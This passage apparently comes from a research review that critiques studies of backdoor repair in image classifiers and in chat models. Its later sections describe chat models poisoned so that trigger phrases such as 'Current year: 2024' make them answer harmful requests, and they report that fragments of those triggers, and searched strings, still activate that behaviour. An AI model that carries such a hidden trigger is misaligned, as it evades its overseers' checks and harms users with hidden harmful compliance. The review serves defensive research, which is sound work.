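Clean accuracy rose slightly in five of the six cases and fell by less than one percentage point in the other, the digits with one patch. The ASR after repair, shown in the last column, rises in the same order as the pixel difference. But there are only six backdoors, and the two with the highest remaining ASR both use waves that cover the whole picture. Such triggers may be harder to recover and harder to unlearn, without the poorer recovery causing the weaker repair. The other four backdoors differ in remaining ASR by less than 0.2 percentage points. Even the least accurate recovered trigger left an ASR of only 2.6%, so these results don't show that repair needs a close match to the original trigger.

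A better test would be to repair the same network several times, using triggers of different accuracy. Sun and colleagues could have done this, since they also ran Neural Cleanse and two other searches on these networks, but they report repairs only with the triggers their own method found.

BadLLM-TG, which uses a large language model to propose triggers for a small text classifier, comes closer to that test. Zhang and colleagues repaired classifiers for three datasets and four kinds of trigger. The abstract gives an average ASR reduction of 76.2%, but in the results table the average ASR falls by 79 percentage points, from 93.3% to 14.3%. The best competing defence left it at 28.0%. Average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, but one film-review classifier whose trigger was a sentence structure dropped from 91% to 70%.

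They also repeated the repair on hate-speech classifiers without the rounds of revision that improve the proposed trigger. This raised the ASR after repair from 8% to 100% for a backdoor triggered by a short sentence, and from 19% to 39% for one triggered by a rare word. The backdoor stayed the same and the proposed trigger got worse, so this is fairly direct evidence that a good trigger helps the repair.

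This finding may not apply to an auditor with clean data. The defender in this study doesn't know which training examples are poisoned, so the fine-tuning set still contains them with their wrong labels. Fine-tuning on them keeps teaching the model the backdoor, and the proposed trigger has to be close enough to the planted one to counteract that. Sun and colleagues repaired their models with clean data, which doesn't teach the backdoor.

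### Other triggers after a repair

Other triggers may still work even when the planted trigger has a low ASR. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, using CIFAR-10 networks repaired by two methods that need no recovered trigger. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons in ways that would bring out a backdoor. NAD fine-tunes it to focus on the same parts of a picture as a clean network.

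The researchers then optimised new triggers on the repaired networks. The table gives the ASR of the planted trigger after each repair, followed by that of the optimised triggers:

| Planted trigger | After BAN | After NAD |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 12% / 81% | 9% / 63% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 9% / 82% | 10% / 68% |
| Blended image (Blend) | 9% / 87% | 8% / 79% |
| Different for each picture (Input-Aware) | 21% / 74% | 10% / 85% |

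With ten classes, a harmless trigger would have an ASR of about 10%, so nearly all these repairs would count as successful by the usual measure.

They also tried unlearning with the planted trigger itself, as a defender could after recovering it perfectly. They fine-tuned the model for five passes through a dataset with the trigger in 10% of the pictures. This brought the planted trigger's ASR close to chance for every attack except Input-Aware, but optimised triggers often still worked. If those triggers use the backdoor, unlearning with a perfectly recovered trigger doesn't fully repair the model.

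### The backdoor direction

To argue that the optimised triggers do use it, Abad and colleagues look at the 512 features that a layer near the output produces for each picture. They average the features of clean pictures, then those of the same pictures with the planted trigger, and take the difference:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

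The backdoor direction is the average direction in which the planted trigger moves a picture's features. Many different pixel changes can produce a similar movement, so there should be more than one way to set off the backdoor.

In a test on 100 clean pictures, moving their features along the direction raised the probability that the network gave the target. The probability started at about 7%, reached about 90% after 60% of the distance that the planted trigger moves the features, and was nearly 100% after the full distance.

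The search for new triggers favors changes that produce the target class and also move the model's features in the direction associated with the planted trigger. Alignment measures how closely a change follows that direction. A change with high alignment should reach the target class through the same internal features as the planted trigger, while an ordinary adversarial change could reach it through any features.

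### Whether the optimised triggers use the backdoor

Alignment with $d$ is weaker evidence that a change uses the backdoor than it seems. Any change that makes a network choose the target has to raise the target's score, and moving along $d$ raises that score in these networks. An ordinary adversarial change may therefore align with $d$ to some extent, whether or not it uses the backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that an attack with no reward for alignment often had similar alignment and ASR to one with that reward, and they conclude that both reach the backdoor. But they may both be moving towards the target class. At one point, their paper defines the backdoor region as all features that the network assigns to the target, which would include those of real pictures of that class.

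A useful comparison would be the direction from clean pictures of other classes to clean pictures of the target class. If the optimised triggers aligned much better with $d$ than with that direction, they would be more likely to use the backdoor.

The optimised triggers are also fitted to each picture separately, so an attacker has to compute a new one every time, whereas the same planted patch works on nearly any picture. Ordinary attacks that are fitted to each picture already succeed on the backdoored networks before any repair. They had an ASR of 97% to 99% on CIFAR-10 for three of the four backdoors when each colour value could change by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range.

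Abad and colleagues also tried unlearning with the optimised triggers, and the ordinary attack is a useful baseline. Each cell below gives the ordinary attack's ASR before unlearning, then the optimised triggers' ASR after the network had trained on them. All the results use the 8/255 limit and the same type of network.

| Planted trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98% / 98% | 75% / 73% | 34% / 37% |
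| WaNet | 99% / 99% | 83% / 83% | 51% / 53% |
| Blend | 97% / 96% | 73% / 74% | 92% / 90% |
| Input-Aware | 22% / 18% | 7% / 16% | 11% / 11% |

The paper treats the high rates after unlearning as a sign that the backdoor survived. But an ordinary vulnerability to adversarial changes would give the same result, because training the model to classify one picture correctly despite a change fitted to it needn't help with a change fitted to another picture. The paper describes Input-Aware as a partial exception, where unlearning lowered the rate on CIFAR-10. However, the ordinary attack rarely worked on that network even before unlearning, so there may have been little for unlearning to reduce.

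The main result is also harder to interpret because the paper gives two limits on the size of the allowed change. The main text uses 32/255, about an eighth of each colour value's range, while the appendix gives 8/255 as the default. The paper doesn't state the limit for the BAN and NAD results, but it was probably the larger one, because at 8/255 the ordinary attack had an ASR of only 22% on the unrepaired Input-Aware network, far below the 74% and 85% that the optimised triggers reached after repair.

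Abad and colleagues report no test of the same attack on a clean control, in either the main text or the appendices. They tested clean networks only with the planted trigger, which had an ASR close to chance. That result confirms that nobody had planted the backdoor in those networks, but not that optimised triggers would fail on them.

If the optimised triggers had an ASR of 80% on a clean network, the repaired networks would be about as vulnerable as one that never had a backdoor, and the repair might have been complete. If the ASR was 10%, most of the repaired networks' 63% to 87% would come from something the poisoning left behind. Without this test on a clean network, the results show that a repaired network can still be attacked, but not that the backdoor is still there. The researchers suggest looking for a single trigger that works across many pictures and models, which they say would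 be the strongest evidence.

### Comparing a repaired network with a clean one

An earlier study did include a clean network. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of the backdoor's internal activity remains after a repair. They pick the neurons in each layer that respond most to the planted trigger and record their activations on pictures with the trigger. They then calculate how similar these activations are in the repaired and the backdoored network, using a standard measure that equals 1 for identical activations. Their backdoor existence coefficient is

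$$\mathrm{BEC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_R^{(l)}-S_C^{(l)}}{1-S_C^{(l)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of layers, $S_R^{(l)}$ is the repaired network's similarity to the backdoored one in layer $l$, and $S_C^{(l)}$ is the clean network's. The coefficient is 0 for the clean network and 1 for the backdoored one. If the similarity in a layer is 0.9 for the repaired network and 0.5 for the clean one, that layer contributes 0.8.

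The coefficient stayed high after several repairs that had brought the planted trigger's ASR close to zero. The researchers conclude that the backdoor was still present but dormant. They could also reactivate it by making the same small change to the planted trigger in every picture, which is closer to a real trigger than a change fitted to each picture.

But the coefficient may exaggerate how much of the backdoor remains. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, so its neurons still largely correspond to the original ones. If the clean network was trained separately, neurons in the same positions may have unrelated functions. The repaired network would then look more like the backdoored one even if the repair had removed the backdoor completely. A clean network that shares more of its training history with the suspect would be a fairer zero point.

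In a later test, the risk depended on the repair. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports attempts to reactivate backdoors in traffic-sign networks after three repairs. With the paper's own method, the attack success rate stayed below 50% in half of the cases, and a repair called SAU resisted reactivation somewhat better. The attack again fitted its changes to individual pictures, so some of its successes may have been ordinary adversarial examples.

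### Alternative trigger words in language models

Language models can respond to parts of a trigger, so a repair that covers only the exact phrase may miss some of them. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors that make two chat models answer harmful requests. (This is a different group from the one behind CSO-LLM.) They cut the planted triggers into fragments and tried each one on 50 requests. These are some of the results:

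| Trigger | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Discussing OpenAI (planted) | 66% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
| AI | 42% | 22% |
| Current year: 2024 (planted) | 66% | 58% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

The ASR ranged from 6% to 70% across the fragments. The comparison doesn't include requests with nothing added, so it is unclear how much the weaker fragments contribute. If the poisoned Llama model answers 30% of harmful requests with nothing added, "gic" has almost no effect. The results for the longer fragments are more convincing, especially for "OpenAI", which worked about as well as the full trigger in both models. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 70% is consistent with a true rate of about 56% to 81%, so small differences in the table aren't meaningful.

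The same study searched for triggers with a method similar to GCG. Most of the recovered strings were gibberish, unrelated to the planted triggers. In five models, their average ASR on 712 new requests was within three percentage points of the planted triggers' average. This is partly because the search kept only strings that reached 90% of the planted trigger's ASR on the requests used in the search. A defender wouldn't know the planted trigger's ASR.

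Li and colleagues then used the recovered strings to repair the models by pruning. For each neuron, they compared the average activation on harmful requests that included a recovered string with the averages on ordinary prompts and on harmful requests without one. If the difference was large, they greatly reduced the neuron's weights. This affected about 0.1% of neurons and lowered the planted triggers' average attack success rate (ASR) from 65% to 2.5%, while the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

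This is good evidence that a repair doesn't need a trigger resembling the planted one, but weaker evidence that the recovered strings used the backdoor. The search looks for strings that make the model process a harmful request like a harmless one, and a jailbreak can do that too. Weakening the neurons that let a request get past the model's refusals might stop both jailbreaks and the backdoor. Testing the recovered strings on a control model without the backdoor would help show whether they used the backdoor or were jailbreaks, and a new search on the repaired model would show whether other strings still work.

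The same uncertainty applies to the repairs in TrojAI, which is why Reese and colleagues regard complete removal of backdoors as unsolved. They call for repairs with provable guarantees and, in the meantime, suggest combining repair with a filter that uses little compute and rejects suspicious inputs while the model is running. The filter can then still catch a trigger that survives the repair.
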